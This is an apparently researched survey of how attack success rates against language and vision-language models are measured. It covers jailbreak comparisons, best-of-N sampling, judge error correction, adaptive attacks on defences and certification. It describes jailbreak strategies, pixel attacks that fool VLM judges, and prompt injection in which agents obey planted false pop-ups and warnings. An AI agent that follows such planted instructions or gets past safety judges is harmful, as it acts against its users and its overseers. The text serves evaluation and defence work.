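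Because the prompts stayed the same, harder prompts can't explain the higher rates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pairing the prompts also shows that GPT-5's overall increase came entirely from prompts with images, on which the success rate tripled, while the rate for text-only prompts fell slightly.

However, the panel of raters shrank from 17 people to 12, and a stricter panel would raise the success rate for every new model. Two families improved, so a stricter panel can't explain the whole pattern, but it could have changed the size of each difference.

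Refusals make the comparison harder to interpret. If a model refuses a share *q* of the prompts and a share *u* of its other replies is harmful, then

$$\text{ASR} = (1-q)\,u$$

Suppose an older model refuses 70% of prompts and 40% of its other replies are harmful, so its attack success rate is 12%. If its successor refuses only 40% and 30% of its other replies are harmful, the rate is 18%. The successor gives harmful replies more often on these prompts, even though a smaller share of its answers is harmful. Ford and colleagues found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often than the older ones. They attribute the Claude models' low harm scores to frequent refusals. Neither study included harmless requests, so we can't tell whether the newer models also refuse those less often.

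A developer may also have trained a newer model on the known prompts or similar ones. This would lower the attack success rate on the fixed set, but new attacks might work as well as before. Such training could explain the improvements in the Pixtral and Qwen models, but not the higher rates for GPT and Claude. Ford and colleagues could access the models only through the developers' interfaces and could not inspect the training data.

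OpenAI addressed part of this problem in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. It used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models had written against earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Astra refused more of the prompts than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did, but OpenAI acknowledges that the older models were at a disadvantage because the prompts were written against earlier models. Fixed sets also stop being informative once every new model passes them. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated attacker, reported that the company's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests.

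### False instructions on screens and in documents

In the tests described so far, the user asks for something harmful. An agent that operates software can also do harm when the user's request is innocent, if it obeys instructions that someone else planted in a web page or document. This attack, called prompt injection, resembles the misleading text that causes wrong answers, but it can change what the agent does as well as what it says.

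*MMA-SafetyBench* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine models on 1,083 fixed trajectories. Each trajectory is a sequence of steps in a harmless task, with a false element, such as a system warning or an official-looking stamp, added to what the agent sees. The tasks involve websites, desktop computers, phones, documents and videos. The researchers prepared the false elements in advance and showed the same ones to every model.

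A judge gave each result one of three scores. A score of 5 means that the agent reached the attacker's target, by choosing to click inside the false button or by producing the output the attacker wanted. A score of 3 means that the attack impaired the agent's work without reaching that target, and a score of 1 means that the agent kept to its task. If *N*₅ and *N*₃ are the numbers of results with those scores and *N* is the total, the two measures are

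$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{N_5}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{SCR} = \frac{N_5 + N_3}{N}$$

where SCR stands for semantic compromise rate. In one desktop task, the user wanted to open a database of natural products, and a false window asked the agent to authorize access. The agent said that it would click the button, but the position it gave was outside the button. That counts as an unsuccessful attack in the ASR, although only poor aim prevented it from succeeding. On desktop tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an ASR of 42.6% and an SCR of 79.0%.

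The second measure probably also includes some ordinary mistakes. Under its instructions, the judge gives a score of 3 when an agent fails its original task without carrying out the attack, and agents sometimes fail even when there is no attack. Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 88% of the desktop tasks without an attack, so ordinary failures could account for up to about 12 of the 36 points between its SCR and ASR.

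The agents' instructions mattered a great deal. The default prompts told the phone agent to deal with urgent dialogs immediately and the desktop agent to trust on-screen prompts, so agents that obeyed a false dialog were partly following instructions. The researchers repeated the tests with a "neutral" prompt, which removed these instructions and told agents not to put pop-ups ahead of the user's task. A third version kept the default prompt but added a rule that the agent must refuse malicious or illegal activity. The table shows averages over the five kinds of task for five of the models, calculated from the published results.

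| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | ASR, default prompt | ASR, neutral prompt | ASR, safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 89.7% | 42.8% | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | 41.9% | 36.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 69.1% | 27.1% | 35.2% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 87.3% | 73.6% | 65.6% | 31.6% |

With the default prompt, Llama seems by far the most robust, but it was also the worst at the tasks. With the neutral prompt, its attack success rate is practically the same as Claude's and Gemini's, so its apparent advantage depended on the prompt.

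Across the nine models, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 55.2% with the default prompt, 50.6% with the neutral one and 19.5% with the safety rule. The neutral result is the most worrying, since half the attacks succeeded even though the prompt warned against them. The safety rule lowered the ASR of every model on every kind of task. Before relying on the rule, a developer should check how many harmless tasks the agent still completes under it, because an agent that refused every task would have an ASR of zero.

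These figures measure only what agents chose to do, because Cui and colleagues did not carry out the clicks or check whether those clicks would have caused damage. The sample is also less varied than the total suggests, since the 209 desktop trajectories come from 42 tasks and the 191 video trajectories from 13 videos. An attacker who could revise the false elements after seeing an agent's response might succeed more often.

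### Developers' own tests with images and screens

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with a fixed set of prohibited requests that combine text and images. Astra generally gave safer replies than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did slightly worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI also reports an improvement against attackers that adapt over several turns, in a test the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a given number of attempts. OpenAI's description of this test does not mention images, so the improvement may not extend to attackers who adapt their images.

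OpenAI's own automated prompt injection attacks failed 99.79% of the time against Astra, compared with 96.23% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained Astra with the same general method of automated attack, so this test may favour it. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, also evaluated Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions. The attacks are fixed, but each scenario allows up to 15 attempts. At least one attempt succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates combine coding, tool use and computer use, and OpenAI does not give a separate rate for instructions hidden in images or on screens.

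Anthropic's July 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5 included 129 scenarios in which an agent used a web browser, and none of the attacks succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the 3/*n* rule, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3%, even assuming the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks. In a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also uses adaptive attackers, outside red teams and a live bug bounty.

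Results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, show how much the setting and the number of attempts can matter. VentureBeat reports that prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the agent used a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. Within 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. The much slower rise suggests that some scenarios were easy to exploit, while in others nearly every attempt failed.

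## When can two attack success rates be compared?

The attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards was 17.8% when the attacker had one attempt and 78.6% when the attacker had 200, with no other difference between the two measurements. If one company published the single-attempt rate for its agent and a competitor published the 200-attempt rate for an equally vulnerable agent, the competitor's agent would look more than four times as easy to attack.

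*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds, given a definition of success, a population of goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. It sets out two conditions for a fair comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two probabilities would be worth comparing even if we knew them exactly. The second, measurement validity, is that each reported rate accurately measures its own probability.

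They compare this to a drug trial. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better, however many patients took part. A confidence interval accounts only for chance, so it can't correct this mistake. Their experiments use text-only models, but most of their arguments apply directly to images because they are about counting and judging successes.

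### One attempt or 392

Their main example is a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and others that compared two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and collects eight responses under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words, for 392 in all. A scoring model selects the most promising response, and a judge decides whether it counts as a success. GCG runs a 500-step search for a string of characters to add to the request, then collects a single response. The reported success rates were 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG.

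If every response to a request has an independent chance *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in *K* = 392 attempts is 0.98. If the chance were the same for every request, a rate of 0.89 would need a success rate of only about 0.56% per attempt. The 0.89 is a best-of-392 rate and the 0.31 is a single-attempt rate, so comparing them doesn't establish which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, which would test 392 of the strings that GCG produced during its search and count a success if any of them works.

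Pixel attacks involve the same choice of which attempts to count. A gradient search with 40 steps produces 40 altered pictures. An evaluator who shows the model only the last picture will usually report a lower success rate than one who shows it all 40 and counts the attack as successful if any answer is wrong, even though the search is identical.

How much extra attempts help depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the rate is 20% for both one attempt and 49. If instead 10 requests always succeed and each of the other 90 has an 11%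 chance, the single-attempt rate is still about 20%, but 49 attempts succeed on nearly every request. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it above zero for others, and the second effect matters far more when one success is enough.

Whether two success rates can be compared also depends on how each evaluator combines the results of several attacks. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one attack works (the worst-per-image error from the first section), and others use it for the success rate of the single best attack (the worst-single error). Choosing the best attack on the same inputs used to score it also inflates its success rate. If ten attacks each have a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tries each on its own 100 inputs, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average, purely by chance. The evaluator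 can avoid this bias by choosing the attack on one set of inputs and scoring it on another.

### Asking again as a baseline

A simple check is to repeat the unaltered request as many times as the attack gets to try. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which had allowed each jailbreak about 50 tries per request. On Llama 2 7B, a single unaltered attempt had succeeded on 31% of the requests. With 50 responses per request at a temperature of 2.0, the rate was 83%. In the earlier comparison, the best jailbreak had reached 88%, give or take 4 points, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap between the best jailbreak and repeating the unaltered request means little, but most of the jailbreaks did worse than repetition.

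A temperature of 2.0 is very high, and an attacker who can't change the setting couldn't use it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. When Llama 2 7B answered each of 50 requests once, a judge model found no harmful responses. When Llama answered each request 100 times, the judge found at least one harmful response for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the share at about 42%. If all the requests were equally difficult, a 50% success rate in 100 attempts would correspond to 0.7% per attempt. A test that asks each of the 50 requests once would then have about a 70% chance of finding no harmful responses.

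Every new attack needs a baseline of this kind to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of trying many times. The same applies to attacks that aim for wrong answers about pictures. If a VLM answers a question correctly 95% of the time at its usual temperature, there is a 92% chance that it will give at least one wrong answer when the unaltered question is repeated 50 times. Fooling it at least once in 50 tries is therefore almost no evidence that an attack works. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating the question is pointless, and a better baseline is random noise of the same size as the attack, drawn the same number of times.

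Allowing two attacks different numbers of responses can also reverse which one has the higher success rate. Nguyen and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on the model Vicuna. DeepInception, which sets the request in a fictional story, succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each. Rewriting, which rephrases the request repeatedly, succeeded on 64% with up to 25 responses. When both were allowed up to five responses, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain all of the reversal. The exact figures are also uncertain because the test used only 50 requests and no repeated runs.

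### Which cases are in the denominator?

In FusionAudit, Zhang and colleagues attacked each model only on the questions it had answered correctly on clean inputs, so the success rates for a weak and a strong model are based on largely different questions. The table compares two models under the whole-answer attack.

| Model | Questions in the denominator | ASR | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
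| BLIP2 | about 297 | 43.1% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 1,240 | 38.3% | 51.0% |

The success rates differ by about 5 points, which could be due to chance with a sample as small as BLIP2's. But at least 943 of the questions in Qwen3.5-9B's denominator are missing from BLIP2's, because BLIP2 got them wrong even without an attack.

Two models can have the same attack success rate (ASR) even if one is much less robust on the questions that both answer correctly. Suppose a test has 20 easy questions and 80 hard ones. A strong model correctly answers all the easy questions and 60 of the hard ones. An attack overturns its answers to 2 easy questions and 30 hard ones, so the ASR is 32/80, or 40%. A weak model correctly answers only the 20 easy questions, and the attack overturns 8 of those answers. Its ASR is also 40%, but it fails four times as often as the strong model on the easy questions.

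An evaluator can correct for this by also reporting the ASR on questions that both models answered correctly. With many models, though, the common set shrinks to the questions that the weakest model can answer, which are likely to be easy. Malik and colleagues report accuracy over all questions before and after the attack. This keeps the denominator the same for every model, but it gives robust accuracy instead of an ASR.

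Jailbreak studies usually calculate ASR over all harmful requests, including those the model would have complied with anyway. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna complied with 24% of unaltered requests on the first try, according to the judge model. An attack that prepends examples of harmful answers reached 44%. If the attack also succeeded on every request that Vicuna complied with unaltered, then for every 100 requests it overcame 20 of 76 refusals, or 26%. That figure, rather than 44%, corresponds to an ASR on the clean-correct set.

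Some requests should be left out when calculating an attack success rate. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused were supposed to violate AI companies' policies, but one is for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others concern political activities, and by their reading of OpenAI's policy at the time, complying would clearly be a violation in one case, borderline in seven and clearly acceptable in two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Wrong reference answers cause the same problem in visual question answering.

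### A denominator that changed between models

*PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) built 47,524 harmful prompts with images by using five attack strategies against open VLMs. It then tested other models on a selection meant to contain the same 1,100 attacks per strategy for every model. MML, a strategy that hides the harmful request in the picture, succeeded 76.0% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 84.6% against GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.4's rate in one category is 71.76%, which matches 61 successes out of 85 attacks and is impossible with the planned 80. Across all ten categories, the rates for GPT-5.4 fit a total of 1,185 attacks, while those for GPT-5.5 fit the planned 1,100. The 8.6-point gap may therefore partly reflect different attacks.

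The choice of strategies matters more. The table compares the success rates, in percent, for two of the models, with averages calculated from the published results.

| Attack strategy | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| BAP | 15.9 | 43.6 |
| IDEATOR | 30.5 | 32.5 |
| FC Attack | 61.0 | 63.5 |
| CSDJ | 78.8 | 74.8 |
| MML | 76.0 | 2.8 |
| Average of all five | 52.4 | 43.5 |
| Average without MML | 46.5 | 53.6 |

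Claude Opus 4.7 looks safer when all five strategies are averaged, but GPT-5.4 looks safer when MML is excluded. A slightly different set of MML attacks for GPT-5.4 is unlikely to explain a 73-point gap. Both averages are correct, but each depends on a list of attacks that the researchers chose partly because they were cheap to run. An average would measure overall risk only if its weights matched how often attackers use each strategy.

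Gallivanone and colleagues also conclude that the models are most vulnerable to requests about economic crime and cybersecurity. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against such comparisons because nobody has checked that the requests in different categories are equally difficult. The cybersecurity requests may be milder than the others.

Attack success rates also depend on how empty responses are counted. A company's filter may block a reply before the user sees it, and PHANTOM counts such cases as failed attacks. Replies were blocked much more often with the Claude models than with GPT or Gemini. Counting blocked replies as failures makes sense for measuring the whole product, including its filter, but they should be left out when measuring the model alone. If an attack succeeds in 40% of all cases and the filter blocks another 20%, the success rate among the unblocked replies is 50%.

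### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Let *a* be the true rate, the share of responses that really are harmful. A judge flags some of the harmful responses correctly, and this share is its true positive rate (TPR). It also flags some harmless responses by mistake, and this share is its false positive rate (FPR). Harmful responses make up a share *a* of the total and harmless ones 1 − *a*, so the expected reported rate is

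$$\text{expected ASR} = \mathrm{TPR} \times a + \mathrm{FPR} \times (1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the reported rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The table shows how the judge must classify 100 responses from each system to produce these rates.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 50 | 50 |
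| Harmful responses the judge flags | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless responses the judge flags | 8 | 15 |
| The judge's mistakes | 20 | 20 |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system, but it misses more harmful responses from system A and raises more false alarms on system B. Using the same judge, even one with the same overall accuracy on both systems, therefore doesn't make the comparison fair.

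Changing how responses are judged can reverse which of two models has the higher attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests with Claude Haiku and 40% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the responses were judged by a set of fixed rules. When ChatGPT judged them, the rates were 64% and 36%.

False positives matter most when real failures are rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for content moderation. Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Two models whose true attack success rates differ tenfold, at 1% and 0.1%, would then get similar reported rates of 5.9% and 5.1%.

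Repeated attempts increase the effect of false alarms on the attack success rate. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent. If an attack counts as successful when the judge flags at least one of 392 responses, a model that never produced anything harmful would have a reported success rate of about 98%.

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, she can solve the formula for the true rate:

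$$a = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

For system B this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, which is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate the two error rates from a human-labelled sample. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses labelled for each system, uncertainty in the judge's error rates alone gives each corrected rate a standard error of almost 5 percentage points.

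*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the judge can barely tell the two kinds of response apart. With a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45%, the denominator is 0.1, so a 2-point error in the reported rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected one. Reusing one set of labels for several models also assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them, which is not true in the example of systems A and B.

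### How reliable are the judges?

The simplest judge searches each response for a refusal phrase, such as an apology, and counts the attack as a success if there is none. Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with a trained classifier and with Qwen3-30B, which scored how specific and convincing each response was. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Guarani had a success rate of 96.0% according to the refusal-phrase method, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to Qwen3. This attack ranked first of eight under the first two methods and last under Qwen3. The researchers checked 50 responses by hand and found that in 31 of them Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. The refusal-phrase method counts these translations as successes because they contain no refusal, even though they don't help anyone commit a crime.

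Qwen3 counted DeepInception as successful in 37.3% of cases, while the classifier counted none, so Qwen3 was not always the strictest judge. Nobody had validated Qwen3 against human labels for these responses, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which judge was right.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares safety judges with people. People rated 6,642 responses from five attacks on four open language models, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Four commonly used safety judges classified a balanced selection of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful according to the human ratings. The judges did only slightly better than chance. Combining them didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

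People had rated only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This makes the test much harder than judging ordinary responses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and a judge flags those 50 along with 50 harmless ones. It classifies 950 responses correctly. But if another judge that makes the same errors classifies only the 100 flagged responses, it will get just 50 right. The coin-flip result therefore doesn't imply that the judges are useless in general, and it can't be used to estimate the TPR and FPR that the correction needs.

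People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) as harmful and the other 5,205 (78%) as harmless, though the paper swaps the two percentages. The harmful share differed between attacks, and multiplying each attack's success rate by its harmful share changed their ranking. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which can try a request up to 10,000 times with small random changes, went from the most successful attack to the least. This method may overcorrect, because it assumes each success rests on one flagged response. If 22% of flagged responses are harmful and an attack collects ten for the same request, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 92%, assuming independence. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

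These experiments used only text, but the result matters for VLMs because they also answer in text. A judge of a VLM's answer may also need to see the picture, in which case whoever altered the picture can influence the judge too. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this risk with 11 judging procedures built on two open VLMs. The judges rated pictures, rather than answers about pictures, for quality or safety from 0 to 100.

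Random noise changed most scores by less than 3 points. Blur had little effect on LLaVA-1.5's quality scores but lowered some of Qwen2.5-VL's by up to 12 points. An optimized change with a budget of 8/255 raised Qwen2.5-VL's safety scores on 750 unsafe pictures by 17 to 55 points, depending on the procedure. An evaluator who had tested the judge only with noise would have considered it reliable.

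The optimized changes hardly affected GPT-5, whose quality scores rose by less than one point. The paper describes this as successfully deceiving the model, but such a small effect would rarely change a verdict. These attacks targeted the judges directly, so it is also unknown how often an attack designed to fool one VLM misleads the VLM that judges its replies. Evaluators can avoid the problem by giving the judge the original picture, or only the question, the reference answer and the model's reply.

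### What a report has to state

Someone who only wants to prove that a failure is possible needs none of this, because one confirmed example is enough. To make a success rate comparable with another, a report has to state:

- what counts as a failure, and where the questions or requests come from
- the threat model and the attack budget, including the size of the pixel change, the number of search steps and the number of random starts
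- how many responses the evaluator judged for each input, and whether one failure among them was enough
- the rate for a single attempt, the rates for larger numbers of attempts, and the rates for unaltered inputs with the same numbers of attempts
- which cases are in the denominator, how the model did on them before the attack, and what happened to empty or blocked responses
- which judge decided, with what instructions and threshold, and whether it saw the altered picture
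- the judge's TPR and FPR against human labels, separately for each model and each attack
- the number of cases, and how much the result varied when the evaluator repeated the whole procedure.

When two reports state all of this but describe different choices, readers can recalculate the rates on a common basis only if the researchers have also published the result of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the records of earlier ones were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

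## Can either kind of test show that a model is robust?

Neither adversarial probing nor passive testing can show on its own that a model is robust. A model is robust under a threat model only if no allowed input makes it fail, and every test tries only a tiny fraction of the allowed inputs. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because it means that no attack works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker has to find only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none can.

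A found failure proves that failures exist, but the success rate of a search is only a lower bound on the risk. If *R* is the true share of questions on which a model can fail within the attack budget, and *R̂* is the share on which the search succeeded, then

$$\hat{R} \le R \le 1$$

A better search can raise *R̂* without any change in the model, as the two extra attacks in FusionAudit did.

A good benchmark score gives an upper bound on the average failure rate for questions from the same source as the benchmark's. By the 3/*n* rule, a perfect score on 1,000 randomly chosen questions puts that rate below about 0.3%. The score gives no bound for other kinds of questions or for inputs chosen to cause a failure.

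### How weak attacks made defences look strong

Researchers learned from work on image classifiers to distrust failed searches. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose inventors said they were robust to attackers with white-box access. Seven of the nine interfered with the gradients. PGD follows the gradient, so it fails when the gradient is missing, random or zero, even though pictures that fool the classifier exist.

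The seven defences did this in three ways, and each had a remedy:

- Some added a step with no usable gradient, such as a filter that cleans the picture first. The attack runs the filter as usual, but when it computes the gradient it treats the filter's output as equal to its input. This is nearly true of a filter that changes little.
- Others altered the picture at random, so that each gradient reflected only one random draw. The attack averages the gradient over many draws.
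- Others passed the picture through a very long chain of computations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The attack rewrites the problem in terms of other variables that avoid the chain.

With these remedies, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, while staying within the original threat models. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six and to 55% for the seventh. For three of the six, these figures are for the defence without the adversarial training that its inventors had combined with it. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which does not hide gradients, kept accuracy at 47%.

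A very confident model can also hide its gradients by accident. Suppose a classifier gives the right label a score of 5 and the only other label a score of 2. The right label then has a probability of 95%, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to the remaining 5%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the label the classifier gives any picture, but the remaining probability is now about e⁻³⁰⁰, which the computer rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published classifier with nearly this problem. Almost all its gradients were zero until they divided its scores by a constant, and PGD gave a realistic picture of its robustness only after that change.

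### Checking the attack

Carlini and colleagues turned these lessons into guidelines in 2019. Above all, they want evaluators to use an adaptive attack, which is designed against a particular defence after studying how it works. Evaluators should assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except any fresh random numbers it generates. The guidelines also list simple checks that can reveal a faulty attack. Most of these checks compare two attacks, one of which has every advantage of the other and so should do at least as well.

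1. Run the attack with one step and then with many. If one step works better, the longer search is probably getting stuck.
2. Raise the budget. Every picture allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the success rate should rise and must not fall.
3. Remove the limit altogether. Success should reach 100%, since the attacker can now swap in a picture that has a different right answer.
4. Compare the attack with others that have less information, such as transfer attacks and query attacks. The white-box attack should win on individual pictures as well as on average.
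5. Try random noise, with at least 10,000 draws per picture. It should not find failures that the gradient search missed.
6. Double the number of steps. If success rises, the first search stopped too early.

The third check needs a different baseline for VLMs. At a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey, and a classifier can then only guess. But a VLM can still answer some questions from the text alone, as Qwen3-VL-4B did for 40% of its MMBench questions. At that budget, a VLM's accuracy under attack should therefore be no higher than its accuracy with a grey picture.

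The attack on LLaVA and Llama described earlier failed the second and third checks. But even an attack that passes every check can be much weaker than the best possible attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that their list is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy all of it.

### Standard attacks and tailored attacks

Even after the guidelines appeared, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more defences from leading conferences, although the inventors had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. The researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one needs tuning to its defence.

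Croce and Hein took the opposite approach a month later and automated as much as they could. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with large steps and halve the step size when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or when progress stops. After each halving, they resume from the image with the highest loss so far. The third attack also uses gradients but works differently from PGD, and the fourth uses no gradients.

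One of the two PGD versions uses a loss that very confident models can't disable. If *z* stands for the classifier's scores, the basic form of the loss is

$$-\frac{z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{best wrong}}}{z_{\text{highest}} - z_{\text{third highest}}}$$

With scores of 5, 2 and 1, this gives −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = −0.75. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.75, so the gradient does not vanish the way it did with cross-entropy.

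Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, it was lower by more than 10%. They offered AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench included more than 120 defended models tested with AutoAttack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard lists the best known accuracy next to the AutoAttack result, which allows for tailored attacks that lower accuracy further.

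AI agents may eventually take over the work of tailoring attacks to each defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break published defences on their own. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of the real ones, while a stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. These results date from March 2025, and agents have since improved so much that the figures are probably far too low for current models.

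Defences for VLMs raise the same doubts. Malik and colleagues found that randomly changing the picture before the model sees it raised accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders. They present this as a defence against black-box attackers. The random changes also make the gradients random, so a proper test would need an attack that averages over those changes. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) proposes another defence that acts when the model is in use, and acknowledges that adaptive attacks have defeated earlier defences of this type.

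### Are the problems still well defined?

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2026) argue that the situation has worsened with general-purpose language models. Their position paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, says that researchers now study problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the image produces a wrong label. The change has to be small because, if the attacker turns a cat into a dog, "dog" is the correct label. Harmful instructions are unacceptable whatever the input was, so there is no similar reason to limit what the attacker may write. It is also unclear which successful attacks matter, since getting a model to repeat a harmful text on request does not reveal a new weakness.

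The search for attacks is also harder, because no formula measures harm and text can't change in tiny steps as pixels can. Rando and colleagues say that people still find stronger attacks than programs do, although their evidence is from 2024. Without a strong automatic search, defenders can't test their own work properly. Evaluation then depends on fallible judges and on commercial models that change without notice.

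They also consider the reply that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but see little improvement in the worst case and argue that weak evaluations make progress hard to measure.

How much of this applies to attacks with images depends on the attack.

| Attack | Clear definition of success? | Natural limit on the change? | Gradients available? |
|---|---|---|---|
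| Wrong short answer, open-weight VLM | Yes | Yes, the right answer must stay the same | Yes |
| Wrong short answer, closed VLM | Yes | Yes | No |
| Picture that makes an open-weight VLM comply with harmful requests | No, it needs a judge | No | Yes |
| False instructions on a screen | Often, such as a click on a false button | No | Only with open weights |

The argument hardly applies to the first row, because attacks such as those in FusionAudit have a reference answer, a pixel budget and a gradient, just as attacks on classifiers do. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that needs little compute for its gradients because it calculates them only through the image encoder, although FusionAudit found that encoder attacks miss most failures in deep-fusion models.

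With longer answers, the definition of success becomes vague, as it did for the descriptions in Zhao and colleagues' tests. In the third row, a search can follow gradients, but a budget of 8/255 is only a convention, since the attacker supplies the picture and doesn't need it to look like anything in particular.

Robustness to small pixel changes is clearly defined, but Rando and colleagues note that it remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

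### Proving that no small change works

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter a result. It bounds robustness from the other side:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{true robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}$$

The method that scales best to large models is randomized smoothing. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, adapt it to VLMs:

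1. Make *n* copies of the picture and add different random noise, with standard deviation σ, to each.
2. Give every copy to the VLM with the same text.
3. Have a judge sort the replies into classes, such as harmful and harmless.
4. Take the majority class, and calculate a lower confidence bound, *p*, on how often noisy copies produce it.
5. If *p* is above one half, certify the radius

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

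Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The radius is a distance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which run from 0 to 1. The method works because a small change to the picture hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies around it, so it can't change the size of the majority by much.

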